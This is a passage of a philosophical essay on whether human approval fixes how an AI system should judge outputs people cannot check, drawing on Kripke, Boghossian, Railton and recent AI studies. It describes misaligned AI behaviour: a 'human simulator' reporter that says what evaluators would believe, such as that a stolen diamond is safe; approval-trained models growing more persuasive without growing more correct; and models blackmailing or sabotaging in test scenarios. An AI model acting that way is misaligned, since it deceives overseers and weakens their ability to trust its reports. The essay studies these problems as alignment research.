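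This suggests that good behaviour on easy cases won't automatically carry over to hard ones. But Kordi and colleagues also found that how hard a question is for models has little to do with how hard it is for people. The correlation between a question's difficulty for models and the number of reasoning steps it requires was 0.49 in one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 in another. Their results therefore don't directly show what happens when a system moves from outputs people can check to outputs they can't. The engineer can't check the long reports because of their length, but a system might find them no harder than the short ones.

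An unfamiliar case can also differ from the training cases in ways other than difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) describes models trained on 802 easy planning tasks. Almost every training method improved their performance on harder tasks of the same form. When the same procedure appeared in a different form, the training gave almost no benefit and sometimes lowered performance. However, a two-stage training programme did produce substantial transfer between forms.

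### When another feature fits as well as truth

If human simulators are a real danger, systems trained on approval should sometimes become better at convincing people without becoming better at the task. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wen and colleagues that found this in language models trained with human feedback. One would expect this if the evaluators sometimes approved wrong answers, since those approvals are labelling mistakes.

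Canavan and colleagues studied methods that try to avoid the problem by using few human labels or none. Some train a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input. The researchers trained one probe to separate true from false statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to solutions of school mathematics problems. Other methods use no labels and search inside the model for something that behaves like truth, for example by taking opposite values for a statement and its denial.

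The researchers gave each method two solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong, and then added a distraction unrelated to correctness. When the text mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of grammatical tense lowered it by less than two.

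In another test, the methods had to judge whether public political statements were factually correct. Almost all produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Canavan and colleagues think the methods pick up whatever feature is most prominent inside the model, and someone's agreement is more prominent than the tense of a verb. They ran these tests on a 2024 language model with 8 billion parameters, so the exact numbers may not hold for the strongest current systems. But the tests show how a learner can settle on something other than truth even when no label is wrong.

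*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a newer remedy, which trains a language model under oversight of varying quality and tells it how good the oversight is each time. The method later tries to draw out what the model has learned about an ideal evaluator. This might defeat a reporter that simulates one particular evaluator, because training shows how verdicts change as oversight improves. But none of the training verdicts come from an ideal evaluator, so "what is true" and "what the most careful human would believe" could both fit all of those verdicts and still give different answers in the ideal case.

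### Addition beyond the trained length

Barman and colleagues trained each model on 50,000 sums and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. They found that accuracy fell steeply on longer additions.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
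| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with column markers | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

The column markers in the last row show the model which digits belong in the same column. They contain no instructions for adding or carrying, yet they raised accuracy on the longest sums from zero to about a third. So what the model brought to the data made a large difference to how it continued.

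The other models' low scores show that they do not add long numbers correctly, but this doesn't mean they learned something like quus. They might be following some other rule, or no stable rule at all. They might also have trouble reading long numbers, a possibility that Barman and colleagues don't rule out.

Even a correct answer may not show which rule produced it. In a separate test, the researchers gave models a step-by-step procedure for addition and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B, a larger model, got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but carried out the procedure correctly in only 24 of those 90. With 35-digit numbers, it got 39 of 100 right. These are small or medium-sized models working without tools, so the results are weak evidence of how well AI can calculate today.

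### Preferences that training did not specify

The human simulator is dangerous because it is competent enough to answer unfamiliar questions coherently, while answering a different question from the one asked. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found this kind of coherence in a much simpler setting.

Brown and Young trained artificial agents to find objects in small mazes. Suppose an agent earns its reward by reaching a red cross. "Go to crosses" and "go to red things" both earn the full reward, and they conflict only in a maze that contains, say, a blue cross and a red ring. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one goal each and another 96 on two goals in succession. They then placed every agent in mazes with two objects, 100 times for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Some of the objects had colours or shapes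 that no agent had seen in training.

The agents mostly behaved sensibly in these mazes, although nothing in their training required it. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the chance of choosing one object over another depended on the difference between their scores, as in the formula for reward models. Scores fitted to some pairs of objects correctly predicted, for about 90% of the other pairs, which object an agent would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, consistent with earlier findings about this type of network.

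The order of training also mattered. Agents still valued features of their first goal after training on the second. If the two goals shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and learned less about what was new in the second goal. Swapping the order of two such goals could significantly change an agent's final preferences. A developer who looked only at the last stage of training would miss part of what determines which extension the system learns.

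In the maze experiments, no one had decided whether an agent trained to find red crosses *ought* to prefer blue crosses or red rings, and the reward didn't settle it. Brown and Young could still establish which preference each agent had, and they developed a method for predicting it from the agent's training history. So there can be a clear answer to which rule a system has learned even when nothing makes any rule the correct one. However, these were toy agents trained with an automatic reward, not human judgements.

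### When the same approved action comes with different reasons

The clearest evidence from large language models comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop a model from misbehaving in fictional scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

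Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant always resisted, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then used responses in which the assistant resisted and also reasoned about its ethics and values. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with roughly three times as much training data. Someone judging only the action would give both kinds of response the same verdict, yet training on them led to quite different behaviour in new scenarios.

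Another dataset looked much less like the test. In it, a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Training on it also reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, with less than a twentieth of the data, and the resulting model did best on a broader automated check for misbehaviour. The low rate depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and act, the rate rose to 19%.

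Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents that discussed how the models were supposed to behave, and then gave them the usual alignment training. Two models could learn different values from identical alignment training, depending on which documents they had seen earlier, because the alignment examples fitted both sets of values.

So a developer can influence how a system extends human judgements by giving it reasons and background as well as verdicts. This should encourage the engineer, who could explain why she rejected a report instead of just rejecting it. But Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out scenarios in which Claude would still act harmfully. Lindsey (2026) was less hopeful about Anthropic's models in December, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that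 attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that one of the newest models, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Its written reasoning may then reveal less about the rule it follows, which is one reason Anthropic's researchers are putting more effort into inspecting models' internal activity.

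### Where there is no answer key

Kutasov and colleagues could measure their progress because blackmail was clearly the wrong choice. The scenarios were unfamiliar to the model, but the people testing it could check its choices, as researchers can check answers to long sums and hard exam questions. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, also relied on checkable results when they had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour. They chose failures that public tests can measure, and contrasted them with problems such as eliciting latent knowledge. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers on the measurable failures.

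Tests with known answers can expose a system that simulates a hurried or poorly informed evaluator. They can't distinguish a direct translator from a system that simulates the researchers who wrote the answer key, because the two give the same answer whenever the researchers know it. Looking inside the system might tell them apart if the methods become good enough.

Even perfect knowledge of the learned rule would leave open which claims can be right or wrong. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political claims about what should be done. They wanted each method to give extreme scores to the solutions, which are right or wrong, and middling scores to the political claims. Some methods were good at ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones, but none was much more confident about the mathematics than about the politics. On a measure where 50% means equal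 confidence, every method scored below 60%.

The researchers counted this as overconfidence only because they had decided beforehand that the political claims had no definite answer for the methods to find. They could not have learned that from the scores. If the engineer's system gave a confident verdict on trading flood protection against farmland, tests could reveal which trade-off it had learned. But someone would have to look for a fact about the engineer to find out whether she was committed to that trade-off.

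## Do the evaluator's dispositions fix the extension?

One fact to look for is how the engineer would respond if someone asked her for many more verdicts than the seven she has given. This is a fact about her *dispositions*, which people can have for years without showing them. You have probably been disposed to answer 125 to 68 + 57 since childhood, even if no one ever asked you. So although quus may fit every sum you have done, it doesn't fit the answers you would have given to other sums.

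Kripke rejects the simplest dispositional theory of meaning, on which you mean addition by "plus" if you are disposed to answer every question of the form "What is x plus y?" with the sum. The corresponding view of approval is that the correct verdict on an output is the one the evaluator is disposed to give. Developers have reason to like this view because they can investigate dispositions by experiment, and the evaluator can have a standard without being able to state it. Kripke's three objections, about finitude, error and normativity, apply to approval too, but not with the same force.

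### Cases the evaluator can't reach

Some numbers are so long that you would die before hearing them in full, so you have no disposition to give their sum. Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, calls such numbers inaccessible. Kripke's sceptic can redefine quus so that it agrees with addition on every pair of numbers you could add and gives 5 for every other pair. Your dispositions to give sums fit both functions.

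An evaluator rarely meets outputs too long to read in a lifetime. If the engineer read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, she would get through about 2.6 billion words in 60 years, so she could never finish a report of three billion. But she can finish the three long reports on her desk, and she will have an opinion of each. For some outputs, an evaluator would only say "I can't tell". Still, a worker asked to pick the better of two responses will usually pick one, even if it isn't possible to tell which is better.

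Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, doubts that dispositions are finite in the way Kripke claims. A brittle glass is disposed to break in infinitely many places, including on a rock near Alpha Centauri, even if it would decay during the journey. In the same way, you might have a disposition that covers enormous sums, although you would die before finishing them. For Blackburn, the relevant answer is the one you would reach by repeating procedures you are already disposed to use. This raises the separate question of whether repeating small steps can determine the answer to a sum that you could not finish.

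Boghossian accepts that a finite object can have infinitely many dispositions but denies that you have this one. The glass could break on Alpha Centauri just as it is now, but you would need a far bigger memory and a far longer life. A Volkswagen Golf can't overtake a Bentley when both are at full speed, and what it would do with a Ferrari's power doesn't show that it can. We may imagine better circumstances for you, such as a quiet room and a good night's sleep, but your powers must stay roughly the same.

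The same distinction applies to the engineer. If she would reject report 10 after a good night's sleep, that is a fact about her own dispositions, but if she would reject it only with 5,000 pages of calculations in her head at once, the fact is about a better engineer. The better engineer's verdict might still be the right standard, but we would need to defend it on grounds other than the actual engineer's dispositions.

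Another reply is that the engineer is disposed to reject every wrong report, but the length of report 10 stops her from showing it. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it wouldn't break if you dropped it, because the packing *masks* the disposition. Boghossian, following the philosophers Handfield and Bird, answers that the packing is outside the glass, whereas a person's limits at arithmetic are inside the person. By this test, the engineer's limited memory doesn't mask a disposition to reject every wrong report.

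The robber's screen in front of the vault camera is more like packing, because it is outside the viewers and they would say the diamond was gone if someone removed the screen. But we can call the screen a mask only if we assume that the viewers' standard is about the diamond. If they only wanted a video with a diamond in it, the screen would not interfere with anything.

### Mistakes that would count as correct

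The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem of error with someone who regularly forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say she is adding badly, but if her dispositions determine what she means by "plus", she must mean a different function, addition without carrying, and 28 is the right answer.

This problem is worse for approval than for addition. A person who forgets to carry is unusual and others can correct her, but nearly everyone would approve some outputs that are wrong in ways they can't detect. The people who watched the simulated robot hand were disposed to approve when the hand was only in front of the ball, so on this view hovering there was a good way of grasping the ball. Report 10 would also be a good report, because the engineer would approve it. The satisfaction rule would correctly extend her approval, and we should want the human simulator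 as our reporter, even when it says that a stolen diamond is safe.

The view also makes it hard to say what an uncheckable output is. If the correct verdict is whichever one the engineer is disposed to give, she judges everything reliably, including report 10, so no report she has a verdict on is uncheckable. Two versions of report 10 with the same calculations could also differ in quality because one had a more reassuring summary.

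This result is acceptable for some outputs. If the engineer asks an AI system for a joke to open a speech, and she and her colleagues would all laugh at it, the system may have nothing else to get right. But developers would also be applying the view to dams, where the result is unacceptable.

Blackburn answers the problem of error by also counting people's dispositions to withdraw their answers. Someone who says that 19 + 19 is 28 may change her mind when she counts two groups of 19 objects. Blackburn therefore suggests that the correct answer is the one you would give *and keep after investigation*. If someone showed the engineer the wrong calculation on page 2,311 of report 10, she could redo it, and she would withdraw her approval. So the amended view doesn't have to imply that every persuasive falsehood is correct.

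But the amended view has to say what counts as an investigation. A clever and misleading critic might also persuade her to withdraw her approval of report 8, which is correct. If an investigation is any discussion that changes her mind, the correct verdict depends on whom she talks to last. If it is a discussion that reveals real errors and no imaginary ones, the view already assumes a standard of correctness, and her dispositions are only a way of detecting what meets it.

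### Normal conditions

Another way to deal with mistakes is to count only the verdicts people give in good conditions. Kripke replies that someone might forget to carry precisely when they are well rested and in pleasant surroundings. Boghossian adds that there could be creatures who, unlike humans, add best when they are tired and the room is noisy. They could still mean addition, so meaning addition can't consist in giving sums when rested and undisturbed.

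Jared Warren proposed a more careful version in 2020. As the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, you mean addition if you are stably disposed to give the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. A situation is normal if nothing is interfering with your thinking in general, such as drink, exhaustion or mind-altering chemicals. Your disposition is stable if the ratio of other answers to sums tends to zero as you answer more questions. Suppose you gave 10 other answers in your first 100 questions, 100 in your first 10,000 and 1,000 in your first million. The ratio would fall from about 0.11 to 0.01 and then to 0.001, and your disposition would be stable if this pattern continued. If you kept giving one other answer for every hundred sums, the ratio would stay at about 0.01 and your disposition would not be stable.

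The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that a person with this disposition might mean addition and get her sums right, or might mean some function like quus and keep getting it wrong. "Normal" would have to rule out the second possibility for each of infinitely many deviant functions. It is hard to see how it could do so unless it included the condition that she means addition, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

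This objection may be unfair to Warren, because it assumes that a person could have the stable disposition and still mean something else, which Warren's theory denies. On that theory, someone who stably gives sums in normal situations means addition, and there is no further fact for her to be wrong about.

But this defence fails for the engineer. She is sober, rested and undistracted when she approves report 10, and she would approve any number of reports like it. So her disposition is stable and her situation is normal, but relying on her verdict might cause a dam to burst. A defender could call a situation abnormal whenever a report contains an error its reader won't notice, but this gives the right result only by building the correctness rule into the definition of "normal".

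### What she will say and what she should say

Even if the engineer's dispositions matched the correctness rule on every report, Kripke would still object that they show only what she will say. In Kripke's words, "the relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive". If you mean addition, you *should* answer 125, even if you are tired and about to say 115.

Even if meaning isn't normative, a standard for AI outputs has to be normative. The engineer's disposition to approve a report lets us predict that she will sign it. But that prediction gives the dam's operators a reason to raise the water level only if her approval is good evidence that the calculations are right.

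Boghossian thinks this objection proves less than Kripke hoped. A utilitarian can hold that producing happiness makes an act good without holding that "good" *means* "produces happiness". Similarly, the evaluator's disposition to approve an output could make it good even if "good output" doesn't mean "output the evaluator is disposed to approve". This is quite plausible for the joke, but for a dam report it raises the problem of error again.

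Boghossian prefers an argument about explanation. You are disposed to say 125 *because* you mean addition, and nothing explains itself, so meaning addition can't be that disposition. Likewise, the engineer is disposed to reject a short report containing a slip because she cares about correct calculations. A defender of the dispositional view might answer that a general disposition can explain a particular one, as a cautious temperament explains why someone is disposed to refuse a certain investment. If that is right, the argument from explanation is weaker than the argument from error.

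### A reward model as the standard

If a person's dispositions are patchy and unreliable, a reward model might seem to be a better standard, because it can score any text and doesn't get tired. A developer could propose defining the extension of the engineer's approval by the model's score.

Kripke considers the same idea for addition. When a real machine's wires melt or its gears slip, it can give an answer its designer didn't want. But another designer might have wanted gears that slip at exactly that point, and for that designer the same machine would be working perfectly. Kripke concludes that whether a machine malfunctions "is not a property of the machine itself". Blackburn illustrates the point with two physically identical calculators that always give the same answers. One was meant to add but was built with a fault, so some of its answers are mistakes, while the same answers are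 correct for the other, which was designed to compute a deviant function.

Boghossian discusses an even simpler device from an article by Stabler. A wire sends out as many electrical pulses as it receives, so it can represent the function f(n) = n. Suppose it stops working after the 57th pulse. Stabler says it was still computing f(n) = n, because it would have kept transmitting pulses if it had stayed in normal working order. But someone could define normal working order as conducting 57 pulses and then stopping, and nothing about the wire determines which definition to use. Under the 57-pulse definition, a wire that carried a 58th pulse would be faulty.

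A reward model can fail in a similar way when a faulty chip changes one of its scores. Developers can handle this by treating the mathematical function defined by the model's trained parameters as the standard, whatever a particular chip does. The problem is more serious when the hardware computes a score correctly but the score is plainly wrong, such as a high score for meaningless text. Developers can call this an error in the reward model only because they wanted the scores to follow something else, such as the quality of the text. If the score were the standard, a language model that learned to write high-scoring nonsense would be writing excellent outputs.

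The developer would also have to explain why this reward model is the standard rather than another that fits the engineer's verdicts equally well but scores report 10 differently. Each model defines a definite function, but neither function determines which model extends her approval.

People have no designer who could say what counts as a breakdown. Some philosophers appeal to natural selection instead, and say the brain is working normally when it does what it evolved to do. Boghossian doubts that this helps with addition, because natural selection wouldn't have favoured any particular response to numbers too large for any human to take in. Natural selection is just as unlikely to have favoured a particular response to a 5,000-page report.

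### All of her dispositions together

Jackman, in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*, argues that these objections work only against theories that tie a word's meaning to one special set of dispositions. Jackman instead defends a holistic view, on which your words mean whatever makes the best overall sense of everything you say and would say. On this view, every disposition helps determine the meaning, though none is infallible.

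Comparing how entrenched dispositions are explains mistakes without a list of ideal conditions. Suppose you would call a distant raccoon a cat in poor light. You would also call it a raccoon up close, and you would deny that shining a torch on a cat turns it into a raccoon. These two dispositions are more entrenched than the first, so calling the raccoon a cat is a mistake. To show that answering 125 is a mistake, the sceptic needs to find a more entrenched disposition that conflicts with it. Enough evidence of that kind would show that you meant quus, not that there was no fact about what you meant.

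Jackman also has a partial answer to the problem of finitude. You couldn't add two inaccessible numbers, but you would reject 5 as their sum at a glance. Asked to add 1 to an enormous number ending in 7, you would change the 7 to an 8 and ignore all the digits in front of it. These dispositions count against functions that suddenly change when the numbers get large. Jackman admits that they don't exclude every deviant function, since one might differ from addition by a single digit in the middle of an enormous sum.

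Holism helps more with the engineer than the other replies do. Blackburn points out that someone who follows a deviant rule tends to differ in other ways too. A bricklayer who understands "add two bricks at a time" to mean two up to a thousand and four after that might object to the instruction, because he can't carry four. If the engineer followed the satisfaction rule, she wouldn't mind learning that a report she had approved was wrong, as long as it had satisfied her. She would have no reason to pay for a second opinion, or to be angry with a consultant who had hidden an error from her. Most engineers aren't like that, which counts in favour of the correctness rule.

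However, this depends on giving some dispositions more weight than others. The table below compares the verdicts she would actually give on the ten reports with those of the three rules.

| Rule | Agrees on the seven short reports | Agrees on report 8 | Agrees on report 9 | Agrees on report 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | yes | yes | yes | yes | 10 |
| Correctness | yes | yes | no | no | 8 |
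| Short-and-correct | yes | no | yes | no | 8 |

A simple count would favour the satisfaction rule, but Jackman says that an interpretation should preserve a person's central beliefs at the expense of peripheral ones. The engineer's concern for sound calculations seems likely to be more central than her opinions of reports 9 and 10, and if it is, the correctness rule wins. But Jackman leaves open what the best interpretation should maximise, which might be the truth of her beliefs, her rationality, or her resemblance to other people. These could favour different rules, and a developer would then have to choose between them.

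Holism also leaves some questions without an answer. The engineer may be disposed to protect farmland when she talks to farmers and to prevent floods when she talks to people downstream, and neither disposition may be more entrenched. Jackman finds this unsurprising for words like "red", since nobody's use of the word determines exactly which things are red. The lack of an answer is a bigger problem when a system has to recommend one plan.

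### Dispositions and time

Guardo (2023), in *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein's Challenge*, argues that dispositions would not be enough even if they covered every case. ("Kripkenstein" is a nickname for Wittgenstein as Kripke reads him.) If people had already answered every possible addition problem, their answers would fit addition, but they would also fit *grus*, a function that gave the sum in the past and gives 5 from now on.

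The dilemma concerns whether dispositions include dates. If they don't, Guardo argues, they can't distinguish addition from grus. If they do, you might now be disposed to answer 125 when asked on your fiftieth birthday. But then something in your mind must represent that day, and the sceptic can ask what makes it represent your birthday and not your wedding. Lane similarly argues in *Semantic Dispositionalism and the Rule-Following Paradox* that dispositional theories take for granted what makes two signs instances of the same sign.

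Dispositions without dates may fit addition better than grus, because addition has no dates in it either. But choosing addition for that reason means preferring the simpler rule, and that preference would need its own defence. Guardo's dilemma also applies to every instruction, not only to those about uncheckable outputs.

A more ordinary problem about time does matter especially for uncheckable outputs. The engineer's dispositions will change, perhaps because she has read hundreds of persuasive reports by the system she is evaluating. The strange conclusions of report 9 might come to seem obvious to her, or she might stop looking for certain kinds of error. On the simple dispositional view, the correct verdict would then depend on the day, and nothing in the view determines which day counts.

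### Outputs close to the checkable ones

Dispositions are most useful for short reports that the engineer hasn't rated yet. An extension has to agree with her on these too, which can only mean agreeing with the verdicts she *would* give. Her dispositions therefore exclude a rule that matches her verdicts on the seven reports but approves an eighth short report with an obvious mistake, even if nobody ever shows her that report.

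Her dispositions also cover some outputs she doesn't have time to check now. Suppose a report is too long to check this week, but she could check it in a month with her current abilities. The extra time changes her circumstances and not her abilities, so by Boghossian's test the verdict she would reach is still hers. The boundary isn't sharp. As reports get longer, she needs more than time, because by the later chapters she can no longer remember what the early ones assumed.

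For reports beyond that point, her dispositions settle more rejections than approvals. If a 5,000-page report adds two loads wrongly on page 40 and its conclusion depends on the total, she can reject it without reading the rest, much as you can reject 5 as the sum of two enormous numbers. Suppose a report contains 10,000 calculations and she checks 300 at random. She is almost certain to find an error if 500 of the calculations are wrong, but has only a 3% chance if one is. The other 97% of the time, she would be disposed to approve the report, even if that error would make the dam fail.

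## Does an idealized evaluator's verdict fix the extension?

A better engineer, one who could hold the whole report in her head and never got tired, would find the single wrong calculation among the 10,000. Many philosophers and AI researchers therefore define the correct verdict as the one people *would* give in better conditions, not the one they are disposed to give now. Let I stand for those conditions. The proposal is then:

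An output is good if and only if the evaluator would approve it under conditions I.

The standard still comes from the evaluator, as on the dispositional view, but now she can make mistakes. Her approval of report 10 is a mistake if she would reject the report under I. However, I is unspecified, and different ways of specifying it can give different rules. Some wouldn't be extensions of her approval, because an extension has to agree with her on the outputs she can judge. For example, an engineer with a vastly better mind might find the seven short reports crude and reject some that the actual engineer correctly approved by her own standard.

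### Ideal observers and ideal advisors

Roderick Firth published a well-known version in 1952 as an account of what moral words mean. Ben-Moshe summarizes it in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* as the view that a moral word applies to something if any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. According to a summary from EPFL, a Swiss university, Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, perceives everything, has no stake in the matter, and is dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Firth excluded moral facts because the account would be circular if the observer already knew what was right.

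Firth accepted that this amounted to "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe objects that we have no clear way to find out how such a being would react, or reason to be bound by its reactions, and prefers Adam Smith's 18th-century *impartial spectator*. This is a well-informed bystander with no personal interest in the case, whom people learn to imagine by noticing how others judge them. But the more an idealized evaluator resembles us, the fewer new outputs it can judge. The engineer could easily imagine an impartial spectator, perhaps a careful colleague from another firm, but that colleague couldn't check report 10 either.

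Peter Railton used idealization in 1986 to explain what is good for a particular person. Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country, feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus is an idealized Lonnie who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, history and circumstances and makes no errors in reasoning about means to ends. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, and on Railton's account that is what is good for Lonnie. Lonnie-Plus serves as an advisor, so what he would want for himself doesn't matter.

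Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, offers a more general formula, on which something is a value if and only if we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. He says this leaves five questions, including which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. Both matter for AI. If "we" are dam engineers, the reports that count as valuable may differ from those that would count if "we" included everyone who lives below a dam.

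### Extrapolating humanity's wishes

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI system should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense Fred wants box B, and a helpful friend would give him that one. Yudkowsky extends this idea to everything people want. In his proposal, the system should work out what we would wish if we knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer growing up together.

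Yudkowsky named three of the difficulties he expected. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolation is, *muddle* is how much the extrapolated wishes contradict one another, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain those wishes to us as we are now. The system was to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed, and to need less agreement to hold back than to go ahead.

Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*, made a more precise proposal in 2012. Researchers would record a lot of data about one person's brain, and a mathematical definition would pick out the simplest model that fits the data. The definition would then describe what happens when the modelled person has a computer of unlimited power and a very long time to think. At the end, the person writes down the goal that the AI system should pursue. No one has to run this deliberation, because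 the system only has to reason about how it would end, as a mathematician can reason about a number too large to write out.

Christiano did not regard this as an adequate way to control AI, but it shows that an idealization can be completely definite. If the mathematics specifies every detail, there is a fact about what the person would write, even if nobody knows it. But we can't derive from the mathematics why this deliberation should be the standard, rather than one with a different person, computer or simplest model.

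### Neutral conditions and circular ones

If we describe the idealized conditions I in terms of memory, time and information, without saying that the evaluator gets the right answer, we have no guarantee that she will. Kripke makes this point against philosophers who say that, with a large enough brain, you would answer every addition problem with the sum. He asks how anyone could know this, since extra brain matter might drive you insane or lead you to follow a rule like quus. "A larger brain" also describes many different changes, which could lead to different answers.

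The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supposes that some sums would take a brain the size of the universe. The engineer needs far less than that. With a perfect memory and a few years to spare, she would very probably find the mistake on page 2,311 and reject report 10. But we expect this because we assume that she cares about correct calculations and would still care about them with a better memory. Kripke makes the same point about addition. When we say that you would give the sum if you had a bigger brain, we mean that you would give it if you had the means to carry out your intention to add. That is true, but it assumes that you intended to add, which is what the sceptic questions.

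We could instead build correctness into I by requiring that the idealized evaluator judge correctly. This guarantees the verdict we want but makes the account circular. The philosopher Crispin Wright warned against describing ideal conditions as "whatever it takes" to judge correctly, because the resulting formula is true of any subject. The engineer, under whatever conditions it takes to count trout correctly, would say that the reservoir holds 4,112 trout if and only if it does. That doesn't mean her judgement determines how many there are. So even if such a formula is true of good reports, it doesn't show that her approval makes them good.

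Firth's way of avoiding circularity works fairly well for dam reports. We can stipulate that the idealized engineer knows every fact about the dam and every step of the arithmetic, including that the calculation on page 2,311 is wrong. This isn't circular, because a fact about arithmetic isn't a verdict on the report. She still has to decide that a report with such an error deserves rejection, but she would have to change very little to do so.

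Idealizing the evaluator works less well for a plan that trades flood protection against farmland. The engineer could know how many fields the plan would flood and how many lives it would save, and still not know how many fields a life is worth. If she can't work out what to care about for its own sake from the facts she has now, it isn't obvious that she could if she had all of them.

Wright's view of intention suggests another use of idealization. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he holds that your best judgement about your intentions determines what you intend. We could then ask the engineer which standard she meant to apply, instead of asking for her verdict on report 10. She can answer that today with the abilities she has, and would presumably say that she meant correctness. I think this is the most promising way to rely on her judgement, at least where she has a standard in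 mind. But for the farmland plan she may have no such judgement to report, and a better-informed version of her might form one for the first time.

### When the idealization changes what is being judged

In 1978 the philosopher Robert Shope described a mistake now known as the *conditional fallacy*. Someone commits it by defining how something is by how it would be under some condition, and forgetting that the condition could change it.

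Suppose an AI system adds the warning "No engineer has checked this report in full" to report 10. The warning is true, and the dam's operators need to read it. But if I includes checking the whole report, then under I an engineer has checked it, so the warning would be false and she would reject it. A definition that used her verdict under I would count a true and useful warning as a bad output.

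Railton's advisor avoids this problem by judging the actual situation. Lonnie-Plus knows everything and doesn't want more information, but can still see that Lonnie needs some. Similarly, an engineer who had read all of report 10 could see that the warning is useful to people who haven't.

Some of the problem remains, because becoming an advisor may change what a person cares about. In a 1994 paper on well-being, David Sobel suggested that a fully informed self might see its former self much as we would see a future self with severe brain damage, and might even think that such a limited person would be better off dead. Railton acknowledges that information and new abilities could disturb the interests they are supposed to reveal. He compares this to ordinary surveys, which can also affect the preferences they record, and says we need a "perturbation theory" to correct for it.

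That reply is reasonable if the person has interests that exist before the idealization, since we can then ask how far the idealization has distorted them. Railton thinks people have such interests. But if the idealized verdict is itself what makes an output good, we have no prior standard by which to say that the idealization went too far.

### Comparing lives from the inside

Sobel mainly objects to the idea of being fully informed about different ways of living. Suppose the plan for the dam would move farming families into a town. To judge the plan fairly, the idealized evaluator would need to know what each life is like for the person living it, which seems to require experience as well as facts. Sobel considers two ways the evaluator could get this experience.

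If the evaluator lived the lives one after another and remembered them all, the memories would change the later lives. Never having known another life may be part of what it is to live as a farmer, and someone who remembers a thousand other lives can't experience that. If she instead forgot each life before starting the next and recovered all the memories at the end, she would remember being content in the valley and being content in the town, each time by the standards she had then. She would still need a standard for comparing the two, and the memories might not provide one.

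Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes a simpler case with a similar difficulty. You are thinking of getting married, and you know that you will prefer being single if you marry and being married if you stay single. It therefore doesn't help to ask which life you would prefer once you knew what it was like.

These examples still allow some lives to be compared. Almost any evaluator would prefer a winter in a heated house to a winter in a flooded one, whichever she experienced first. So Sobel's objection is strongest where the lives are good in different ways, and in those cases it may not be a flaw in a theory that it ranks neither life above the other.

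Connie Rosati questioned in 1995 whether an ideal advisor would have any authority over the person it advised. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, explains that it starts from the idea that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, describes Rosati's argument that full information accounts build the advisor out of a person's current motives, which can conflict with her ideals about who she wants to be. Suppose flattery easily sways the engineer and she wishes it didn't. If we give her every fact and change nothing else about her, the idealized engineer may still favour reports that praise her.

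Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are also among her motives, so the idealization can take them into account. That seems right, but the idealization then starts from both the engineer's wish to resist flattery and her enjoyment of it. Something has to determine that the idealization should strengthen the wish and weaken the enjoyment.

### The same two facts in a different order

Railton thought we might be able to extrapolate from small changes in belief to what a fully informed person would want. We often know how someone's desires would change if they learned one more thing, and we could add up many such steps. But he noted that this works only if the order of the steps doesn't affect the result, and called that "a big 'if'".

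An example shows how order could matter. The engineer has to approve or reject the farmland plan, and starts with no opinion. There are two facts she doesn't know:

- the *town fact*: without the plan, a flood will probably destroy part of the town within 20 years;
- the *farm fact*: the plan will drown farms that the same families have worked for 300 years.

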